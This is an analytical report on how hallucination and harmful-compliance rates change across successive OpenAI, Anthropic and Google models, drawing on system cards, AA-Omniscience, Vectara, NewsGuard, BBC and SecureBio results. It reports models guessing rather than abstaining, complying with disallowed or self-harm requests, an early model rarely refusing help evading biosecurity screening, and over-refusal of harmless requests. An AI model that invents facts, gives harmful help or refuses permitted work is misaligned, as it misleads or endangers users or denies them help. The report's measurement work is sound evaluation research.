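The test also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. A user who knows the right date can flag a wrong one, but could easily miss a plausible invented detail in an unfamiliar subject. If new models make fewer obvious mistakes but just as many subtle ones, their scores on this test will improve more than their accuracy.

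### The fast models in ChatGPT

OpenAI has reported larger improvements for ChatGPT's faster models, which many people use. According to company figures that Peters gives in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations where users had flagged errors.

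In August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for free users. It tested both on three sets of prompts:

- conversations that depend heavily on facts
- conversations with user-flagged errors
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions

OpenAI found that Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets. Luna cut them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by roughly 30% on the other two sets.

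If the two rounds of testing are comparable, false claims on high-stakes prompts fell by about 81% from GPT-5.3 Instant to the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol (0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19), and those on user-flagged conversations fell by about 75%. Both figures are rough because OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice between the rounds, and any change to the prompts or the grader would also affect them.

These improvements are much larger than the slight one OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, probably in large part because the baselines differed. In July OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-5.5. In August it compared an updated Sol with the faster GPT-5.5 Instant, which may have made more errors to begin with. Astra's larger gains at low reasoning effort are consistent with this explanation.

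The August measures can't extend the series that ended with GPT-5.2, because all three sets consist of challenging prompts. OpenAI also changed the response-level measure to count responses with any factual error, rather than only those with major errors.

OpenAI gave free users GPT-6 Luna on 7 October 2026 and replaced it on 29 October with an updated version that gives shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated version had higher factual error rates than the original on all six of OpenAI's measures. The six measures are probably the claim-level and response-level error rates on the three sets of prompts from August. The updated version's rates were still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna.

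This result looks worse once the shorter answers are taken into account. In OpenAI's health tests, the average answer shrank by about 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. Shorter answers usually make fewer claims, which by itself should lower the share of answers with an error. If answers in the factual tests also shrank, a rise in that share means individual claims became noticeably less reliable.

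OpenAI presented the size of the increase only in a chart. The update applied to free users, subscribers to the cheaper Go plan and people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only after reaching the message limit on their main model. For several groups of users, accuracy therefore improved from August to early October and got partly worse again three weeks later, though the model's name didn't change.

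OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. A version of GPT-6.2 for everyday chat followed within about a week, at first only for paying users. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that this version hallucinates considerably less. That suggests a further improvement for subscribers, but it isn't precise enough to calculate a halving time.

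### Health questions

OpenAI's health tests score all its main models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra on the same scale. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and a grader scores each reply against criteria written for that conversation. HealthBench Hard is a harder version, and HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians. The scores help check the trend in factual errors, but they aren't error rates, because a reply can also lose points for leaving out something useful.

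Long answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,863 characters, which cost it 8.4 points and lowered its score from 48.0 to 39.6. These are the adjusted scores, out of 100:

| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
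|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 57.7 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.6 | 50.9 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | 56.8 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 56.5 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 57.0 | 33.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 58.3 | 36.6 |

Like the factual error rates, scores on all three tests worsened with GPT-5.1 and recovered with GPT-5.2. Much of the drop in these scores comes from GPT-5.1's long answers. Without the adjustment for length, GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on HealthBench and 3 points lower on HealthBench Professional.

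After GPT-5.2, the trend depends on the test. On HealthBench Professional, scores rose with every release. On the other two tests, no model beat GPT-5 until GPT-6 Astra, 13 months later, and Astra's lead on HealthBench was only 0.6 points. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking progress. It says the original test is close to the point where noise hides real differences, and that gains on the professional version have been much better at predicting gains on its other internal tests. Those reasons are reasonable, but they rest on results that outsiders can't check. Scores also improved by far the most on the test OpenAI recommends.

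Health benchmark scores and factual accuracy can improve at different rates. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 8.7 points higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional but made only slightly fewer factual errors on user-flagged conversations. Astra gained a further 4.2 points and made substantially fewer errors.

GPT-6 Luna's health scores confirm the setback on 29 October. They fell from 50.4 to 48.2 on HealthBench and from 27.2 to 22.8 on HealthBench Hard, even though the length adjustment favours shorter answers. Both are below the 53.3 and 28.7 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Luna in August, whereas the factual error rates were lower than August's. The updated model still scored higher than the August one on HealthBench Professional, at 47.4 against 44.1. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards, so the comparisons with August are approximate.

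### Questions with missing information

A model can also invent the material it is supposed to work from. OpenAI tested for this by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. The questions can't be answered without the images, so the correct response is that the image is missing.

GPT-5.2 Thinking did much worse on this test than GPT-5.1 Thinking. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, the failure rate rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. OpenAI attributes this partly to conflicting instructions, because an answer limited to a number cannot indicate that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the format.

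The format can't fully explain the increase. Even when it was lenient, the failure rate rose from 34.1% with GPT-5.1 to 54% with GPT-5.2, and the format had made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 was therefore more likely to answer without the image even when the format allowed it to object, although the same release slightly reduced factual errors in ordinary conversations.

In a related test, the model gets a question that requires a web search, but every search returns an error. GPT-5.2 failed 9.1% of the time, about as often as its predecessor (9.4%). OpenAI later ran a similar test on GPT-6 Astra, in which the model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that search was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both models without the instructions its products use to discourage this behaviour, so the gap could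 be smaller in ChatGPT.

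## Factual errors in independent tests

Outside testers ask models from many companies the same questions, which shows whether factual accuracy is improving at companies other than OpenAI. Their results often conflict, largely because testers disagree about how to score questions a model declines to answer.

### Guessing and abstention

In a closed-book test, the model answers short questions from memory, without searching the web. When it lacks the answer, it can guess or abstain, and that choice can affect the error rate more than any gain in knowledge.

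On SimpleQA, the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini had no more knowledge than o4-mini, but it gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers because it abstained on about half of the questions. The extra abstentions reduced wrong answers by 49 percentage points and right answers by 2. If the two models had about the same knowledge, only about 4% of o4-mini's extra guesses were right.

OpenAI argues that models guess because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model that guesses an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point instead of no chance. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. o4-mini ranks above its successor when only right answers count.

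The proposed solution is to take points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *λ* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth

*p* − *λ*(1 − *p*)

on average. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *λ*/(1 + *λ*). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% sure. OpenAI says that a few extra tests with such penalties won't be enough, because hundreds of widely used tests would still reward guessing.

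More training can't remove the need to abstain. A model can learn spelling from consistent patterns in text, but it can't work out the birthday of a particular person's pet that way, and some questions have no answer that anyone could find. OpenAI concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, but that models can still avoid hallucinating by saying they don't know. This may be easier for a small model, because one that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

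This argument plausibly explains why models guess, but it doesn't establish how much of the hallucination rate comes from the way tests are scored. Abstaining can also be unhelpful. Someone trying to remember the name of a film can easily check a guess, and would be frustrated by a model that left half of all questions unanswered. Someone looking up a drug dose would probably prefer that the model abstain, so no single penalty for wrong answers suits both people.

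### How AA-Omniscience scores answers

The testing company Artificial Analysis built a closed-book test that penalises wrong guesses (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

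If a model gets *C* answers right and *W* wrong out of *N* questions, its index is

index = 100 × (*C* − *W*) / *N*

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Abstentions don't change the score. Under this formula, o4-mini would score −51 on SimpleQA and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4, so the newer model would rank higher.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

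hallucination rate = *W* / (*N* − *C*)

The denominator is every question the model did not answer correctly. This is meant to separate what a model does when it lacks the answer from how much it knows. A model that knows more has fewer questions to guess on, so its wrong answers could fall as a share of all questions even if it was no more likely to decline to answer when it didn't know.

The drawback is that this rate can rise while errors fall. Take two invented models, each tested on 100 questions:

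| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older model | 40 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30/60 = 50% |
| Newer model | 70 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 20/30 = 67% |

The newer model answers more of the same questions correctly than the older one and makes a third fewer errors. Its hallucination rate is higher, though, because it abstains on a smaller share of the questions it can't answer.

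A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it answers hardly any questions. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. The rate is therefore informative only alongside the share of questions the model answers correctly.

Artificial Analysis has since added a penalty for guessing to its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to its methodology, the share of right answers on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the ranking, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. For a model that gets 60% of questions right and 20% wrong, an extra guess improves its ranking only if it is more than about 77% likely to be right. OpenAI called for this kind of change, though it affects only 15% of one company's ranking.

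### Successive models on the first version

Artificial Analysis doesn't always publish the share of wrong answers, but it can be calculated from the index and the hallucination rate. With both written as fractions,

right = (index + rate) / (1 + rate)

and the share of wrong answers is the share of right answers minus the index. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, had an index of 0.26 and a hallucination rate of 0.36, so it got about 46% of questions right and 20% wrong.

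The table covers models tested before August 2026, when the grader changed. The shares of wrong answers for all six models, and of right answers for the three Claude models, come from this kind of calculation.

| Model | Release | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 56% | 39% | 88% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
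| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 59% | 19% | 48% | 40 |

Google's improvement resembles the one on SimpleQA. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the new model's hallucination rate is 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. The share of right answers on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard barely changed, from 56% to 55%. Google had made the model abstain far more often, and wrong answers fell by more than two fifths in three months.

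GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 mainly by answering more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports a 14-point rise in the index, with only a modest drop in hallucination. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of right answers of any model at the time, but when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time rather than declining to answer.

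The hallucination rate alone can be misleading, as Anthropic's models show. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Fable 5 have the same rate, 48%, but Fable 5 gives over a third fewer wrong answers because it answers many more questions correctly. From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5, the hallucination rate rose by a third while the share of wrong answers stayed about the same. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates. The Opus 4.1 figures date from that launch and probably came from an earlier grader, so the comparison with Opus 4.1 is approximate.

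Claude Opus 5 gave more right answers than the earlier Opus 4.8, but also more wrong ones. According to The Decoder, its index was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's in July 2026, and its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. Those figures imply roughly 10 more right answers and 2 or 3 more wrong ones per 100 questions.

Hallucination rates differed more between companies than between successive releases. Oliver Shrimpton's *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) lists rates on the test from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese models. Shrimpton argues that very large models learn to always have an answer. But he estimates that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are in the same size range, and GPT-5.5's rate is 86% while Opus 4.8's is 36%. How a company trains a model to handle uncertainty probably matters more than the model's size.

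### A new grader and higher rates

The 48% for Fable 5 also comes from Shrimpton's post, which cites Artificial Analysis. In its launch article, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the model's index but no hallucination rate. By September it was reporting 63.6% for Fable 5. Opus 5's rate also rose, from 50% at launch in July to about 62% in August, as implied by the index of 37 and 61% right answers that Artificial Analysis reported that month.

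Between those dates, on 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades AA-Omniscience answers. It said the change had a small effect on the overall Intelligence Index, moving most models by less than a point. The effect on hallucination rates was probably much larger. This may be because the new grader marks fewer answers "partial", which would increase both the right and the wrong totals. In the figures above, Fable 5's right answers rose from about 59% to 65% and its wrong answers from about 19% to 22%.

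Comparisons within the new grader's results are safer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 63.6%. The share of wrong answers rose from about 22% to 24%, which offset the gain in right answers and left the index level. The higher hallucination rate means that Fable 5.1 is much less likely than Fable 5 to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

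A safety system passes some of Fable's questions to a different Claude model. At Fable 5's launch, it passed 9% of AA-Omniscience questions to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's score partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest index in September, at 44. It wasn't among the three models with the most right answers, the lowest of which scored 65%, so its share of wrong answers can't have been much above 21%. GPT-5.5's share was 37% in April. The change of grader probably doesn't explain this drop, because the new grader seems to have counted more errors for Claude models. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra also made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor.

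### The harder second version

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test, with 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, replaced the 600 it had already published, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version, and the company warns against comparing scores from the two versions.

In early November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, with a net score (formerly called the index) of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced about two weeks before Carbon, had the lowest rate, at 4%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon did not have the lowest hallucination rate and probably did not give the fewest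 wrong answers.

The difference in rates between the two Gemini models is too large to be due to chance. Carbon did not correctly answer about 1,240 questions, so the 95% confidence interval around its 11% rate runs from roughly 9% to 13%. But Argon's rate is lower because it answered fewer questions. Its net score was no higher than 46, so it got fewer than half of the questions right, while Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. In Carbon, Google released a model that guesses more than Argon but is more useful as measured by net score.

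Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Carbon is preferable if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The test's scoring counts the harm and the good as equal.

The fall from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% to Carbon's 11% can't give a reliable halving time, because the two models were tested on different versions of the questions. Most of the fall is probably real, though, since changing the questions had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate was about 73% on the first version and a calculated 69% on the second.

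### Summaries of a supplied text

A model can also hallucinate when the prompt contains the correct information. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, tests this by giving models a document and asking them to summarize it using only what it contains. A separate model checks whether the document supports the summary. The hallucination rate is a response-level rate, the share of summaries that contain anything unsupported.

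By late 2025, the best models hallucinated in under 1% of their summaries of Vectara's original documents. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that Finix S1-32B, a specialised model from the Chinese company AntGroup, led the leaderboard of 16 October 2025 with 0.6%, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash with 0.7%. The test had fewer than a thousand documents, so that gap is about one summary.

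Gemini 2.0 Flash had been available since February 2025 and ranked second in October, so none of the general-purpose models that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released in those eight months had beaten it. The test may have been close to saturation, or developers may have been concentrating on other abilities. In either case, the leaderboard gave no evidence that the leading models were still improving.

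Vectara then replaced the documents with a larger set of longer and harder ones, and the rates jumped. GPT-5's rate was below 2% on the old documents but above 10% on the new ones. Only the test had changed, so joining the two series would wrongly suggest that GPT-5 had become several times less reliable.

The new series is still missing too many models to show a trend. CodingFleet (2026), using a May copy of the leaderboard, lists many recent models that Vectara had not yet tested on the new documents, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3.

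### Repeated audits of news answers

News audits test the chatbots that people use, usually with web search on. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, repeatedly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims that are circulating online. It gives each chatbot 30 prompts, three for each of ten claims: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request written as if by someone trying to spread it.

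NewsGuard's results for August 2024 and August 2025 were:

| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rejected the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |

The failure rate almost doubled in a year, which NewsGuard links to web search. Instead of declining to discuss recent events, the chatbots began to answer from what they found online, including sites set up to spread false claims. They also rejected false claims more often than before.

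The audit uses new claims each time, so some of the change in the failure rate could come from harder claims. Ten claims are a small sample, even though they produce 300 responses, because different chatbots are likely to get the same claims wrong. A third of the prompts ask for help spreading a falsehood, so the failure rate includes some harmful compliance as well as mistakes.

The BBC's audits cover a broader range of news questions. In December 2024 it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, and its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger study with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, in which 45% of answers had a significant problem.

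The second study added new countries, languages and assessors, so the drop from 51% to 45% doesn't measure progress. The BBC's own part of the study is a better comparison, and it showed some improvement but still many errors. A "significant problem" also covers more than hallucination. In the second study, 31% of answers had serious problems with their sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major problems with accuracy.

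### Why the results point in different directions

Part of the disagreement comes from how testers treat abstentions. In NewsGuard's figures, the share of correct responses rose from 51% to 65%, which looks like an improvement, but the share of false ones also rose, from 18% to 35%, which looks like a serious decline. An index like AA-Omniscience's, which subtracts the false share from the correct share, would have barely changed, from 33 to 30. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, which divides false responses by all responses that weren't correct, would have risen from 37% to 100%, because the chatbots no longer abstained at all.

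The tests also measure different abilities, so a model can improve on one without improving on the others. AA-Omniscience tests memory and willingness to abstain, Vectara tests faithfulness to a document, and the news audits test how well a chatbot chooses among sources. Web search, for example, reduces the need to remember facts but exposes the model to false claims. Google reportedly claims a greater reduction in unsupported claims for Gemini 4 Carbon than for Argon, even though Carbon's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is higher. Both could be true, because ordinary use differs from answering thousands of obscure questions with search turned off.

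Testers also keep making their tests harder. Artificial Analysis and Vectara replaced questions or documents that had become too easy, and NewsGuard picks new false claims for each audit. This keeps the tests useful for telling models apart, but it also keeps failure rates high even if models improve. OpenAI's tests on prompts that resemble ordinary conversations found much lower rates, with errors in around 1% of claims for GPT-5 and the two models that followed it.

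The tests also used different versions of the models. Many of the AA-Omniscience results above come from models set to their highest reasoning effort, which is slow and expensive. The news audits mostly used the free versions of chatbots, which often run smaller or faster models. An improvement in a company's best model may take months to reach its free version.

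## Compliance with openly harmful requests

Testers measure harmful compliance by sending the model openly disallowed requests and having a grader decide whether each reply breaks the developer's rules. OpenAI reports the share of replies that contain nothing disallowed, so the failure rate is one minus that share. A refusal passes, and so does a reply that gives only safe information.

OpenAI replaced its saturated tests with a set of challenging prompts called the Production Benchmarks. It introduced the new set in the system card for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that carries out tasks on the web, and said it would stop publishing results from the older set.

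### Results by type of content

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card compares five successive models on this set. The table below gives their failure rates in percent, with a simple average of the eight categories in the last row.

| Disallowed content | GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 2026) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
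| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Extremism | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Hate and harassment | 19.2 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Self-harm | 7.4 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Gore | 20.0 | 12.3 | 16.9 | 20.0 | 29.2 |
| Sexual content | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Average | 8.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

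The average compliance rate nearly halved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, hardly changed with GPT-5.4, and then rose by half with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 complied more often than GPT-5.4 in six of the eight categories. Help with violent wrongdoing, for example, had fallen from 4.5% to 2.5%, but more than doubled with GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher failure rate than GPT-5.4, released four months earlier, in five of the eight categories. OpenAI writes that the GPT-5.6 models perform similarly to its previous thinking models, except on gore, which is a fair description if the comparison is with GPT-5.5.

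Models improved the most on hate prompts. Their failure rate fell from 19.2% to 1.8% in the 239 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, halving about every 70 days. However, OpenAI had just merged this category with an overlapping one, harassment. In the previous system card, GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of harassment prompts, but in the merged category it failed on none. The prompts, the grading or the model itself must have changed in between. The improvement on the merged test is still large, but a test that kept all the old harassment prompts might show a smaller one. The improvement also didn't carry over to real conversations, at least at first. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in them about as often as GPT-5.1.

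Some categories probably have too few prompts to show a change of a few points. The card gives gore scores for seven models, including the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and all seven scores are consistent with a set of 65 prompts. If the set is that size, GPT-5.5 failed on 13 prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The 95% confidence intervals for the failure rates are about 12% to 31% for GPT-5.5 and 20% to 41% for Sol, so this rise alone could be due to chance. The extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53 prompts, in which case GPT-5.5 failed on four and Sol on two.

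The self-harm set must be much larger, with about 500 prompts or more, because two models' scores on it differ by only 0.1 percentage points. On a set of that size, the rise from 1.3% with GPT-5.4 to 8.3% with GPT-5.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

The two smaller models, which failed on 40.0% and 41.5% of the prompts, provide better evidence of a real change in gore. OpenAI's rule on gore prohibits only graphic or gratuitously gory content, while other rules cover violent role play and help with real violence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards as thezvi, doesn't object to gore when the user wants it, but he treats the result as a warning sign and asks what is going wrong if OpenAI can't control gore.

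The smaller models did at least as well as the flagship on most other content. Terra had a lower failure rate than Sol in all seven other categories. But in OpenAI's factual tests, larger models tended to make fewer errors.

A separate test combines disallowed text with images, and its results follow a similar pattern with much lower failure rates. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, failures on hate fell from 1.9% to 0.1%. Failures on extremism fell from 1.6% to 0.5% with GPT-5.4, then rose to 2.5%. Failures on erotic content rose from 0.1% to 1.4%. OpenAI says the minor regressions in the GPT-5.6 models are not statistically significant.

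In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra performed as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better on the challenging prompts. Astra may still do worse than GPT-5.4 on violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than twice as often as GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of a test with stricter rules for users under 18. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI had previously relied more on protections around the model, but it trained Astra specifically to apply these rules.

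### Conversations about mental health and self-harm

Some failures appear only in a long exchange. To find them, OpenAI simulates a difficult user who responds to what the model writes. The grader checks every reply, and the failure rate is the share that breaks the rules. The test covers mental health, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and self-harm.

OpenAI's results on these subjects have repeatedly improved and then worsened:

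- In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant after working with more than 170 mental-health experts. It says the update cut the number of inadequate replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.
- GPT-5.1, released the following month, had lower scores on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. In December OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had improved on all three.
- The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol tripled the rate of unsafe replies in simulated self-harm conversations, to 9.9%.
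- In September GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three subjects. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from the GPT-5.6 models.

The August rate is high for a test of whole conversations. If each reply failed independently, a conversation with ten replies would have a 65% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply, compared with 29% at the older model's rate. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, which would lower both figures.

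Part of Astra's improvement may only reverse the August setback. OpenAI says its comparison scores may come from later versions of older models, so it could have compared Astra with the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was worse on self-harm than the version before it.

OpenAI has also added tests on self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends. For example, a user might ask several innocent-sounding questions that together suggest they are planning to hurt someone. Astra improved significantly on these tests. These tests resemble hard real cases more closely than open requests do, but there are results for too few releases to show a trend.

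### Refusing too much

A model's rate of harmful compliance can fall simply because it refuses more requests, including harmless ones. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The request doesn't make clear whether the user is preparing a show or making explosives, yet a model trained only to comply or refuse has to do one or the other.

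Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give as much help as they safely can instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. OpenAI says this improves safety and helpfulness, especially for questions that could have a harmless or harmful purpose.

The two rates can still move in opposite directions. OpenAI's biology test has severe requests, dual-use requests (which could serve either purpose) and harmless ones. These are the failure rates, in percent, without the production safeguards:

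| Model | Unsafe replies to severe requests | Unsafe replies to dual-use requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.4 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5, but it gave more unsafe replies. Astra then gave far fewer unsafe replies than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it refused twice as many harmless requests. Astra is still better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, so more refusals can't explain the improvement.

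OpenAI says that all its GPT-6 models were safer and more helpful than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models on its general test. In the biology results, however, every GPT-6 model refused more harmless requests than the GPT-5.6 models in the table. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-6 Luna may score high against jailbreaks partly because it tends to refuse more requests overall, including legitimate ones.

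SecureBio, an outside organisation that studies biological risks, found a similar trade-off with the safeguards on. Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, down from 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that replies it didn't count as refusals can vary a lot in risk.

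Because harmless requests are much more common, a small increase in over-refusal can affect many more people than a large fall in harmful compliance. Suppose that one in every thousand biology requests is harmful, and that SecureBio's rates apply to all biology requests. Out of a million requests, Astra would answer 167 fewer harmful ones than GPT-5.6 Sol but refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones. The real number of extra refusals is probably lower, because harmless test questions tend to resemble harmful requests more closely than ordinary harmless requests do. The extra refusals could also be justified if a single harmful answer could contribute to a biological attack.

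SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the latest flagship that, with the outer classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had behaved better. SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then provided an updated version that refused every request on the task, and it released the model on 17 November. Versions with the full safeguards refused every request throughout.

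OpenAI therefore fixed a large failure in the model itself within about three weeks. The fix is encouraging, but the need for it shows that good refusal behaviour in one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next. OpenAI says in its GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that it adjusted how readily both models refuse high-risk requests after noticing they had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

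### Anthropic's harmful and harmless requests

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic added harder sets of harmful and harmless requests because models were nearing perfect scores on its older tests. It reported that Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests less often than other recent Claude models, and that its overall rate of misaligned behaviour was similar to the lowest among them.

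Harmful compliance has not fallen steadily since then. From Claude Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, the failure rate fell with the claude.ai system prompt but rose without it. The increase without the prompt matters to developers who build their own products on the model, because they might not use Anthropic's prompt.

In a review of the system card for Fable 5.2, the next Fable model, thezvi finds "noticeable slippage" on some harmlessness measures, although most success rates are still very high. He suspects that the model is often right and the grading criteria are wrong, which is plausible given how conservatively Anthropic grades. But if both models were graded under the same criteria, this would explain the newer model's lower scores only if it gave more of the replies that are wrongly marked as failures.

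### Harmful tasks given to agents

An agent can do harm through its actions as well as its words. If an agent sends a fraudulent email and then declines to send a second one, a grader that reads only its final message might record a refusal. OpenAI therefore grades the agent's actions too. Its test includes difficult examples from real use and chats in which the model can act through connected services.

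OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harmful agent tasks and avoiding harmful actions, including when a user asks for help with fraud or planning a violent attack. GPT-6 Sol is also generally better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI gives separate safety scores for chat and for agents in simulated environments, which are wholly or partly synthetic. Subtracting each score from 100% gives these failure rates, in percent:

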